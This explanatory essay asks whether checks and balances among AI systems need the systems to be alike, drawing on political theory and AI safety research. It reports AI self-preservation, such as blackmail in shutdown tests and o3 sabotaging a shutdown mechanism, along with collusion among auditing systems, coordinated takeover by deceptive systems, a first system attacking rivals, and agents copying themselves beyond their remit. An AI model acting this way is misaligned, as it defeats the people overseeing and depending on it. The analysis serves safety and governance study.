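# Whether checks and balances among AI systems require the systems to be alike

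## What checks and balances are, and the ways AI systems can be alike

Checks and balances are arrangements in which several holders of power restrain one another, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the good character of any one of them. Constitutions divide government into branches for this purpose, and rival states have often restrained each other with no government above them. As AI systems take on more work with less human supervision, some people hope they could restrain one another too. This raises the question of how alike the parties to such an arrangement have to be, which political writers faced long before computer scientists did.

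Suppose a company runs its back office with three AI systems. One pays invoices, one writes and installs software, and one negotiates with suppliers. Each receives a log of everything the other two do, and each can freeze an action until a human manager has looked at it. One night the payments system starts sending small sums to an account that doesn't belong to any supplier.

To stop this, the other two first have to notice it, which means picking out a few odd transfers from a log of thousands of ordinary ones. They also have to be willing to act. For an AI system, this need only mean that its training and instructions have disposed it to freeze or report the transfers rather than carry on with its own work. They have to be able to act as well, since a freeze does little if the payments system can override it, and a report does little if no manager reads it. Finally, they must not collude,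 which means cooperating with a party they are supposed to check, at the expense of the people the check protects. For example, the software system might let the transfers through because the payments system lets its unauthorised changes through.

A check is one party's ability and willingness to detect, block or punish another's misconduct, and it fails if any of its four requirements is not met. If each requirement were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, the check would work only about two-thirds of the time.

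A balance of power is an arrangement in which no party, alone or in a likely coalition, can dominate the rest. It often accompanies checks, but either can exist without the other. The three office systems could check each other well even if the manager could switch them all off, and three equally powerful systems could be in balance yet ignore each other's thefts.

### Madison's design

The best-known account of how to build checks into a government is *The Federalist 51* (1788) by James Madison, one of the main drafters of the United States Constitution. Madison held that outside provisions will not keep the legislature, the executive and the courts within their limits, so they have to be kept there by the government's internal structure.

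Under this plan, each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. If this rule were applied strictly, the people would choose the members of all three branches through entirely separate channels. Madison allows an exception for judges, because the work calls for unusual qualifications and because judges with permanent appointments soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Even then, judges would be independent in name only if their salaries depended on the legislature.

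Independence alone does not give anyone a reason to resist. Madison argues that the people who run each branch need both the constitutional means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them. As he puts it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Office-holders who care about their own standing will defend the powers of their office, because their standing comes from it. The scheme does not need them to be virtuous, which makes it especially attractive to anyone who doubts that developers can reliably produce virtuous AI systems.

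Of the four requirements, Madison mainly addresses three. Separate appointment and pay guard against branches being bought off, legal powers enable them to act, and ambition makes them willing to. He says much less about noticing, perhaps because a branch would almost certainly notice if it lost its powers to another. An AI auditor is in a different position, since in the office example the stolen money belongs to the company and neither of the other systems loses anything.

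Madison also did not think the branches could be equally strong. The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so the design splits it into two houses and strengthens the executive. An absolute veto seemed the natural defense for the executive, but Madison worried that presidents would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The essay instead suggests some connection between the executive and the weaker house, so that part of the legislature would have reason to defend the executive's rights.

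The branches are alike in standing, since each holds its powers from the same constitution and has some means of defending them. They differ by design in function and constituency. Under the original plan, the people elected the House, while the state legislatures chose the Senate, where large and small states had equal votes. A law therefore needed a majority of the people, through their representatives, and then a majority of the states. Senators had to be at least thirty years old and citizens for nine years, while representatives had to be at least twenty-five and citizens for seven.

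*The Federalist 62* (1788), which scholars generally attribute to Madison, explains why the two houses were made so unlike. It argues that having two houses doubles the public's security, because a scheme to usurp power must corrupt both instead of one. But that helps only if the houses are unlikely to scheme together, and the essay argues that "sinister combinations" become less probable in proportion to the difference in character between the two bodies. It also argues that difference helps one house correct the other's errors. Large single assemblies give way to sudden passions, and a body meant to correct this weakness should be free of it, so the Senate should be smaller and its members should serve longer. Madison wants the houses to differ in every way that still lets them agree on proper measures, and he admits that so complicated a check will sometimes block good laws along with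 bad ones.

Dividing the government does not by itself protect against a majority of citizens that captures all of it. Madison had already addressed this problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787), where he defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. A minority faction can cause trouble but loses the vote, while a majority faction wins and so becomes the judge of its own cause. For example, when a legislature of creditors and debtors makes a law about private debts, the larger group decides the outcome.

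Such a majority can't act if its members never share the same motive at the same time, or if they share it but cannot organise. Madison argues that a large republic makes both more likely. It contains more religions, trades and kinds of property, so fewer oppressive aims will appeal to most people at once. When one does, the people who hold it will have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together. People who know that their purpose is unjust also distrust their accomplices, and the distrust grows with the number of accomplices they need.

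In the same essay, Madison considers the opposite cure, giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, and dismisses it as impracticable because human reason is fallible and human abilities differ. It is practicable with AI systems, because a developer can copy a model as many times as the hardware allows. A population of copies might contain no factions. But if the copies share an aim that runs against human interests, they are already the united majority that Madison feared, without the variety that was supposed to obstruct it.

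American experience has since cast some doubt on the idea that separate offices produce opposed ambitions. In a 2006 article, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties overwhelm the constitutional structure. According to a summary in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Congress's institutional self-interest does little to restrain the president when one party controls both branches, as has been the case more often than not since 1832. The courts do not make up for this, because judges generally uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or silently accepted. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein admired the article but thought it overstated in places. He cited Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who had tried, without much success, to protect the powers of Congress during a Republican presidency.

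Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, objects more broadly that scholars who look only at conflict between the parties underestimate the conflict within them. That seems right as far as it goes, and it is a reason not to treat a shared label as proof of shared aims. On either account, though, much of the checking comes from people who disagree, and separate offices do not guarantee disagreement. A developer who gives one model three job titles has separated powers only in the thin sense that the offices are separate.

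### Four kinds of likeness

"Alike" can mean several things here, and they bear on different parts of a check.

AI systems are alike in strength when they have similar capabilities and resources, such as computing power, money and access to other machines. This likeness matters mostly for the ability to act, since a weak auditor may see a theft but be unable to stop it. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the two may reason in much the same way and follow the same rules of conduct but differ greatly in strength.

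AI systems are alike in exposure when they can be harmed or punished in similar ways. Two equally capable models can differ in this respect. Suppose one runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer can shut it down in a minute. The other is available for anyone to download, and copies of it run on thousands of machines under no common control. A threat of shutdown that has some influence on the first model has almost none on the second.

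AI systems are alike in cognition when they have similar reasoning and knowledge and make similar mistakes. This likeness is probably greatest within a model family, a group of models from one developer that share much of their design, data or weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds). An auditor that reasons like the system it audits may recognise that system's tricks, but it may also share its blind spots. Researchers have measured how often different models fail on the same questions. Cognitive likeness also matters for collusion, because a system that can predict its partner has less need to send it messages. The engineer Eric Drexler lists differences among AI systems as one of the conditions that make collusion fragile.

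AI systems can be alike in values by having similar aims or similar views of what conduct is acceptable, and they can have one likeness without the other. For example, two copies of one model might work for rival clients who are bidding for the same contract. The copies have identical cognition, the same trained attitude to lying and theft, and equal strength if the clients pay for equal computing time. Yet each works for an outcome that rules out the other's. Barristers from the same chambers may similarly appear against each other in court, and nobody thinks their shared training makes the trial a sham. But one might hesitate to ask one of them to investigate the other for a kind of misconduct that their whole chambers regards as normal.

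### Whether advanced AI systems will be much alike

How much this matters depends on how varied AI systems turn out to be. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they would be very similar during "takeoff", the period in which AI systems go from modest to transformative abilities. Most discussion of takeoff had concerned its speed, but Hubinger thought the similarity of the systems mattered more. Similarity is a separate question from speed or the number of organisations involved, because many companies could build AI slowly and in competition and still end up with nearly the same system.

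Hubinger's reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can run many copies, and adapting those copies to new jobs is much cheaper than training a new system. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the leading system than to build a rival. A few will build their own anyway, such as a government that does not want to depend on another country's AI, but a failed training run is so expensive that they will imitate the method that has already worked. The first advanced systems will then help to build their successors, and will tend to pass on whatever aims they have. By the time costs fall enough for small, risk-taking groups to build advanced systems, those systems will be well behind the best ones and so less dangerous.

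If this is right, the most important consequence concerns alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Hubinger expected that either all the systems would be roughly aligned or none would be, with a mix unlikely, so the outcome would depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned. The systems would also coordinate easily because their structures would be nearly identical. That would make wars and failed bargains between them less likely, but deceptive systems could wait and then all turn on their operators at once, without an early, clumsy attempt by one of them to serve as a warning.

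If the three auditors in the office are all aligned, their mutual audit has little to catch beyond honest mistakes. If they are all misaligned in the same way, it catches nothing, because no honest auditor is left to report the problem.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that it is a mistake to call AI systems "homogeneous" without saying in what respect. Shah expected AI systems to share their algorithms but differ in fine-tuning, the further training that fits a general model to a particular task. Alignment may well depend on fine-tuning, so shared algorithms would not guarantee similar alignment. Shah still expected alignment to be fairly uniform, but because people would work to make their systems safe. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning only shows it which task to do and leaves its underlying aims unchanged.

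Shah's reply about coordination is more damaging to the idea that similar systems will get along. Shah pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate and strike bargains. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, which refer to whoever holds them. For example, both copies of the bidding model have the preference "I want the contract to go to my client," but only one client can get the contract. Hubinger granted that AI systems would have such preferences, at least insofar as they served human users who had them. But Hubinger most feared conflicts between aligned and misaligned systems, which would not arise if the two never coexisted. Bargaining among aligned systems with different human owners seemed much less risky to Hubinger.

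The two disagreed less about warnings. Shah listed several ways people might learn that an AI system was deceptive. The system might be too incompetent to hide it, or might gamble on a bad plan because it was about to be replaced. A human might demonstrate the deception, or another AI system might expose it. Shah thought that similarity would have little effect on most of these routes, but agreed that it makes exposure by another AI, the route that mutual checks rely on, less likely.

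Others in the same exchange used fighter aircraft to suggest that direct competitors converge on one design. Whichever side built them, nearly all fighters were biplanes with cloth skins in the First World War, and nearly all were metal monoplanes in the Second. A critic answered that the comparison depends on what one counts, because vehicles as a whole vary enormously. The Manhattan Project also developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody was sure which would work better.

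The AI market of 2026 partly fits the forecast. Several companies train their own leading models, so the world has not settled on copies of a single system, but the companies' methods are more alike. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei doubted that a balance of power among AI systems would keep them in check, for reasons close to Hubinger's. He argued that humans vary enormously, while AI systems across the industry broadly share training and alignment techniques, which may fail in a correlated way. He added that, because training is so expensive, all systems may even turn out to derive from a very small number of base models. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and offers this as an insider's judgement, without figures.

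The essay reports some tests that bear on the dispute. When Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude, in a laboratory scenario, that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown. Models from all the other major developers often did the same, which is the kind of shared failing Hubinger would predict. Another result favours Shah. After Claude broke an instruction not to cheat during training, it developed a range of destructive behaviour, but this went away when the researchers changed the instruction to permit the cheating. If one line of instructions during training can make that much difference, two models with a common origin could end up behaving quite differently.

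Hubinger also expected competitors to copy the leader's safety methods along with everything else, since copying would be the easiest and least risky course. Amodei describes an industry in which some companies take much less care than others, and calls for legislation for that reason. As long as companies differ in this way, well-behaved and badly behaved systems are more likely to coexist than Hubinger supposed, and an AI auditor is more likely to differ from the system it audits in whether it behaves well, which is the respect that matters most.

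## Whether the parties must be equally strong

An honest auditor is little use if the system it audits can override it. Several philosophers have concluded from cases like this that people refrain from harming one another only when they are roughly equal in strength. If they are right, AI systems could check one another only as long as none became much stronger than the rest. The writer David Brin has called for AIs of equal strength for a similar reason.

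### The argument from rough equality

The best-known version is in chapter 13 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but thinks the differences are too small to make anyone safe, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. On Hobbes's account, equality first brings war, since people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want. But nobody can expect to win that war for good, so everyone has a reason to accept common rules and a ruler to enforce them.

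In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards them. They could own nothing except what we let them keep. Hume thought Europeans had come to see Native Americans this way, and had thrown off the restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

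In chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart lists "approximate equality" among the plain facts about human beings that explain why every legal system has certain rules. Nobody is powerful enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. This makes a system of mutual forbearance worth having, and it makes punishment workable because the people who keep the rules can usually overpower those who break them. Hart thought international law worked so differently from domestic law partly because states are so unequal in power.

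Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. A party with no other motive for restraint will hold back from harming another only if the harm would cost it more than it gains.
2. Only a party of comparable strength can impose such a cost.
3. So a party much stronger than the others has no reason to hold back.
4. So restraint requires rough equality.

The first step sets aside other motives, such as Hume's "humanity". The second step is weaker. To deter a thief, a householder does not need to be as strong as the thief, only able to inflict more harm than the silver is worth. Hobbes's own example shows this, because the weakest person is no match for the strongest in a fair fight, but each can kill the other, so they are alike in vulnerability rather than strength. Hart's remark about sleep also concerns the vulnerability of human bodies, and it need not hold for software running day and night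 in several data centres.

Hobbes also lets the weak combine. Once they can, the strength that matters is that of the whole group willing to resist.

### What coalitions change

Equal strength is neither necessary nor sufficient for the parties to restrain one another. Suppose there are three parties, and the side with more total strength wins. If their strengths are 5, 3 and 3, the two weaker parties have 6 between them, so they can restrain the strongest together, although neither could do so alone. If the strengths are 8, 3 and 3, they cannot, because 6 is less than 8. If all three have a strength of 4, any two of them have 8 between them and can dominate the third.

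The equal case may still be stable if each party worries about what comes next. Two parties that destroy the third and divide its strength evenly are left with 6 each, and each has to trust the other not to take more than its half. In the 5, 3, 3 case, a weak party that helps the strongest one destroy the other weak party, again with an even division, ends up with 4.5 against 6.5 and no remaining ally. A weak party that thinks that far ahead has reason to defend the other one instead. Among states, Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, found systems with three great powers more prone to great-power war than those with two or with many, though three historical cases are limited evidence.

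Adding up strengths also overstates the power of an alliance, because two parties with 3 each rarely fight as well as one party with 6. If poor coordination reduces their combined strength by a fifth, they have 4.8 and lose to the party with 5. If the strongest party can bribe or frighten one of them into staying out, the other faces it with only 3. Having more parties leaves more room for some to stay out. If ten parties have strength 1 each, only six need to fight to outmatch a single party with 5. But each of the ten may also stay out because it expects the others to win without it.

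### How often states have balanced

States provide the longest record of whether the weaker parties do join forces. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that they generally do. With no government above them, states have to look after their own survival, and a state that grows strong enough to dominate the rest threatens them all. The others respond by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying whatever made the leader strong. He predicted that one state's dominance wouldn't last, because balancing would push the system back towards two or more rival powers.

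Most of the evidence for balance of power theory came from modern Europe, where the theory originated. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore tested it on eight case studies of older or non-European systems. The companion volume, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), describes the cases and the study design. The cases range from Assyria, starting around 900 BCE, to East Asia up to 1900. The others cover Persia and the Greek cities, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, and the Americas before and after European contact.

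The researchers counted an action as balancing only if it was aimed at a state that might come to dominate the whole system. They counted an alliance with that state against a hated neighbour as the opposite. If one state did come to dominate, they still checked whether the others had tried to stop it, because the theory might be right about how states behave and wrong only about the result.

One state repeatedly came to dominate. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the record does not fit any theory on which systems of states tend towards balance. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and similarly concluded, in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva), that the evidence rules out the theory's stronger versions. He thought a weak version was still defensible, in which states face the pressures Waltz described but those don't reliably produce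 a balance.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails, most of which would apply to parties of any kind. Stopping a would-be conqueror benefits every state it threatens, whether or not they helped, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. States nearest the danger may decide that submitting on mild terms is safer than risking destruction, and those further away may join the winner for a share of the spoils. It is often unclear which state is the danger, and if several are growing, an alliance against one may help another to dominate. The rising state can also exploit these problems by buying off its opponents one at a time or bribing their officials. Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, stresses that divide-and-conquer tactics work best when one state is already pulling ahead, which is when the others most need to cooperate.

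Copying the leader is also hard, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt someone powerful inside it, who then resists them. And a conqueror that governs its new territory well can use that territory to conquer more. New powers from outside the system often did restore some balance, as Russia and the United States did for Europe, but anyone hoping to design a balance can't count on a newcomer arriving.

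The eight cases are not a random sample, and systems that ended in an empire may have left better records than those that did not. But the cases are enough to show that the weaker two in a 5, 3, 3 world often fail to combine, even when their combined strength should be enough to win.

### When the weaker side wins

Weak states win wars against much stronger ones surprisingly often, even when they fight alone. Andrew Mack offered an explanation in a 1975 article, *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. A much stronger state is not fighting for its survival, so it cares less about winning than the weaker state does. Its public (or, in a dictatorship, rival members of the elite) will therefore turn against a war that drags on, and its leaders will pull out before they have achieved their aims. On this view, the United States lost the Vietnam War because it had less at stake than North Vietnam and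 an angry public eventually made it leave, not because it lacked firepower.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found three problems with Mack's account. First, strong states often behave as though their survival were at stake when it isn't. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, for example, Britain reasoned that it had to fight two small inland republics because its empire depended on India, and India depended on the sea route past the Cape. Second, the account assumes that a war lasts long enough for the public to tire of it, and doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly. Third, it doesn't explain why the weak have won more often in some centuries than in others.

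In a later book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars since 1800 in which one side greatly outmatched the other. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its advantage shrank steadily:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

These inequalities are somewhat smaller than they sound. Arreguín-Toft measures a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and calls a side "strong" if the result is at least ten times its opponent's. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because a large state has commitments elsewhere, which leaves a ratio of five to one. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy would qualify. That is still a large advantage, which makes the last row of the table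 striking.

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is about strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. If both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. If they use opposite kinds, the war lasts longer, which favours the weak for the reasons Mack gave. After 1945 the great powers built mechanised armies to fight each other in Europe, while insurgents from Algeria to Cuba copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods, so these mismatches became more common.

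The figures partly support this. The stronger side won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which the strategies matched and only 36.4% of the 22 in which they didn't. But 22 wars is a small sample, and weak states don't choose their strategies at random. A state with mountains to hide in and a loyal population is more likely to try guerrilla war, and more likely to win whatever its strategy. The weaker side also won about 35 of the matched wars and 14 of the mismatched ones, so most of its victories came in wars the theory says it should have lost.

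A guerrilla force needs somewhere to hide and people willing to feed and inform it. It also has to leave its farms and families within the enemy's reach, so the strategy depends on some restraint from the enemy. Arreguín-Toft recounts how the Boer commanders met in 1900, after the British had taken one of their capitals, to decide whether to surrender. They were closely divided, and their faith in British civility persuaded them to fight on as guerrillas. The British put Boer civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

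Most unequal pairs of states are at peace. The political scientist Brantly Womack studied how such pairs get along, most fully in *China and Vietnam* (2006), and found that their relations can stay peaceful for long periods without becoming more equal. The weaker state defers to the stronger one by accepting its greater power and not joining its enemies. In return, the stronger state respects the weaker one's autonomy. Each gets something it could not easily get by force. Womack thinks these relations go wrong mainly through misperception. The relationship matters far more to the weaker state, which watches its neighbour closely and reads threats into careless acts, while the stronger state pays too little attention to notice the alarm it is causing. China and Vietnam fought a war in 1979 and spent a decade in hostile stalemate before restoring normal relations in 1991, when the imbalance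 between them was as great as before.

A weaker party can restrain a stronger one if conquest would be slow and expensive and the stronger party has more important goals. This restraint fails when the stronger party can win quickly, will do anything to win, or believes its survival depends on winning. Defending one's own territory is also easier than an AI auditor's task, which is to stop a stronger system from harming somebody else. The French sociologist Raymond Aron thought it also mattered whether the states had similar regimes.

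### Whether the first powerful AI system would suppress its rivals

States need years to conquer one another, which gives other states time to respond. An AI system might need much less time to overpower its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, which is how likely a single system is to become dominant if at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. A power-seeking system of this kind would have a reason to disable its rivals before they could interfere with its plans.

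Their simplest model has two systems, and what decides the outcome is time. The second system starts some time after the first. The first prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence, and the attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready. So the first system wins whenever

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second system starts 15 days after the first, an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence takes about 3. The defence is ready on day 18, well before the attack, and the chance that the first system ends up alone is about 0.3%, allowing for some uncertainty in the three figures. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes only 6, the first system almost certainly wins. Because the defender starts later, the attacker has the advantage in this model even when attack and defence take equally long to prepare. The time a system takes to become powerful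 does not affect the result if it is the same for both.

The first system will not necessarily attack just because it could win. In a second version of the model, each system weighs its chances. If a successful attack is worth V, a failed one F and not attacking N, then attacking is worthwhile when the probability of success is greater than (N − F)/(V − F). For example, if V is 100, F is 20 and N is 60, the system should attack if its chance of success is above 50%. If failure is much worse, with F at −140, the chance must exceed about 83%. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first system to attack in most cases unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

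Mack's reason for hope does not apply here. A strong state often loses because the war matters less to it than to its enemy, and its people tire of the war. A system that expects its rivals to block its goals has a great deal at stake, and it has no public to tire of the conflict, although the humans who run it might fill that role if they still control it.

More rivals make an attack less attractive. The attacker has to divide its resources and beat every rival, and it can't be sure that another system isn't already ahead of it. If it had a 90% chance against each rival, and these chances were independent, it would beat all ten of ten rivals only about 35% of the time. But if all ten had the same security flaw, one attack could work on all of them, and the chance of beating them all would stay near 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that systems should have different vulnerabilities,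 so that an attacker has to prepare separately for each. They acknowledge that very different systems may be harder to align by any one method.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several powerful systems because it does not stake everything on one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values, a single dominant system will probably be misaligned, while a large population will almost certainly include some aligned systems that can represent our interests. The possibility of coalitions makes this less reassuring. If only one of ten equally strong systems is aligned, the other nine could easily dominate it together. It would be safe only if some of them wanted it as an ally or they could not agree among themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for the first possibility, pointing out that small states often have influence as members of alliances. They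 also warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AI systems.

The model is limited to a single round, and it assumes that a defence finished in time works perfectly and that the systems can't bargain. The authors rule out bargaining because the leader could take whatever the weaker system conceded and attack it later anyway, though they grant that a leader with enough to gain from trade might keep its word. The risk of a later attack is a real problem, but Womack's unequal neighbours face it too and often manage it.

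### What a lead of a few months means

In the model the lag is measured in days or months, so it matters how much an AI system improves in a month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates this using the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

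At that pace, the leading developer's model has a horizon 2^(L/3.6) times as long as the follower's, where L is the lead in months. The last column of the table shows what would happen if progress became twice as fast.

| Lead | Ratio of horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 102 |

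If one treats the horizon as a measure of strength, two equal followers can together restrain a leader whose horizon is less than twice as long as each of theirs. That means a lead of less than one doubling time, which would be 3.6 months today. Four equal followers could restrain a leader with a lead of up to 7.2 months, and eight a lead of up to 10.8 months, so each extra doubling time of lead requires twice as many followers. If progress became twice as fast, two followers could no longer restrain a leader three months ahead.

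Horizons are a crude measure of strength. Two models that can each do a 15-hour task can't necessarily do a 30-hour task together, so the coalition may be weaker than the sum of their horizons suggests. But a follower with more computing power can run more copies, which the horizon doesn't measure. A horizon twice as long also doesn't mean that an attack takes half the time to prepare. The table is more useful for showing how quickly a fixed lead grows in importance than for predicting who would win.

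Progress may well speed up, because AI now does part of the work of developing AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably contributed more than half of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

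In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a lead of a few months could upset a balance among AI systems. The top companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their models are fairly interchangeable. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same lead could make one company's system too strong for its rivals to match. The public might then have nothing to protect it from the leading company's AI except that AI itself.

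Cotra considers keeping several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange precisely and that a closer race would leave each company less time to make its systems safe. One alternative Cotra favours is to require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no one could build up a secret lead.

This conflicts with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendation that each system be unsure whether it is ahead, because a system that might be behind has more reason to defend itself than to attack. Secrecy could well discourage a leader from attacking. But in the historical cases, uncertainty about who was the threat also helped stop the weaker states from combining in time. In a world of 5, 3 and 3, where the weaker two can win only if both act, Cotra's openness seems better, though it would help them little once the leader has reached 8.

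## Whether each party must be open to punishment by the others

A system that could overpower its rivals may still leave them alone if attacking would make it lose something it needs. Whether threats can restrain AI systems therefore depends on what each system needs and whether the others can take it away.

### When a threat deters

A threat deters an act when the expected cost of punishment exceeds the gain from the act. If G is the gain, p the chance of punishment and L the loss that punishment brings, the condition is

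G < p × L.

The chance of punishment, p, depends on every step needed to bring it about. If the other parties notice half of all thefts and act on 60% of those they notice, p is 30%. The formula assumes the wrongdoer keeps its gain even when punished. If the others also take back the gain, the wrongdoer profits only when it escapes punishment, and the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L, which is easier to meet.

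In the office from the start of this report, the payments system needs a lot of computing time, and the other two systems can ask the manager to cut its budget. The negotiating system needs hardly any computing time, but it needs suppliers to believe what it tells them. The table measures gains and losses by how much they help or hinder each system's own goal.

| System | Misconduct | Gain | Chance of punishment | Loss if punished | Expected loss |
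|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Diverting money | 10 | 30% | 50 (computing budget) | 15 |
| Negotiation | Lying to a supplier | 6 | 20% | 40 (reputation) | 8 |

Both threats work, but neither would if the manager swapped them, because a smaller budget would make little difference to the negotiating system and suppliers' opinions make no difference to the payments system. The two losses don't have to be measured on a common scale, because each system weighs its own gain against its own loss. So each party needs some exposure to punishment, though not necessarily the same exposure.

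A very strong system can be little exposed to punishment by the others. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib discusses a model in which humans and AI systems each decide whether to attack the other. He says the model does not apply to an AI so strong that it risks little by fighting. For such a system, p × L is close to zero, whatever the others threaten.

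### Why software is hard to punish

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents will respond to incentives because they pursue goals and change course when circumstances change, which is also what makes them useful. A punishment that sets back an agent's goal should deter it, whether or not the agent is conscious, but it is difficult to punish the right thing.

They illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, investigators discover that his network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and the records name a copy of the first agent that nobody will claim.

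In another thought experiment, identical twins Anna and Betty live in a world where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so a court has to tell the twins apart. But if both are content whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the court has to punish both. Similarly, a Brazilian court ordered both identical twins in a paternity case to pay child support because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it.

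Copies of an AI system could be like either pair of twins. Suppose the payments system runs as 100 copies with a single shared goal, and deleting all of them would set that goal back by 50. Deleting one sets it back by about 0.5. With a 30% chance of punishment, the expected loss from a theft is then 0.15 rather than 15, so a theft that gains 10 is well worth the risk. If each copy cares only about its own success, deletion is a serious threat again, but the other systems have to find the guilty copy among 100 that look the same. If they choose at random, its chance of punishment falls from 30% to 0.3%.

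Backups weaken the threat in a similar way. If someone restores a deleted agent an hour later, it has lost an hour, and it may have no record of what it did wrong.

Some agents may also care little about being shut down, and others too much. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern to their copies. The models may simply have been trying to finish their task, which they couldn't do once shut down.

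The threat of shutdown won't deter an agent that is indifferent to it, and it gives an agent that resists shutdown a reason to hide its misconduct or disable whoever could switch it off. Smaller penalties, such as losing a tenth of its computing budget or its permission to approve large payments, are probably safer, because they hinder the agent but still leave it something to lose. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it retires, partly to give them less reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will help only if the agent's goals are in the weights, and not in, for example, a particular conversation or a swarm with a shared memory. If the promise works, it also makes shutdown less of a punishment.

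### Brin's proposal

David Brin would give powerful AI systems identities they cannot easily shed. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, Brin says people usually imagine AI as the tool of a few companies and governments, a swarm of copies that spreads everywhere, or one all-powerful machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. In his view, societies have only ever restrained powerful people by making them compete, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets, and the same method might restrain AI.

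Brin therefore wants AI systems to become separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength". Each would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a part of itself that stays in the memory of one particular computer, though the AI could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and rivals could check an AI's identity by contacting its kernel, much as one asks to see a driving licence, and could refuse to deal with an AI that failed the check. Less capable AIs would need a registered one to vouch for them. An AI that lost its kernel, because a court ruled against it or the computer's owner disowned it, would have to find another trusted host, return in a better version or live as an outlaw.

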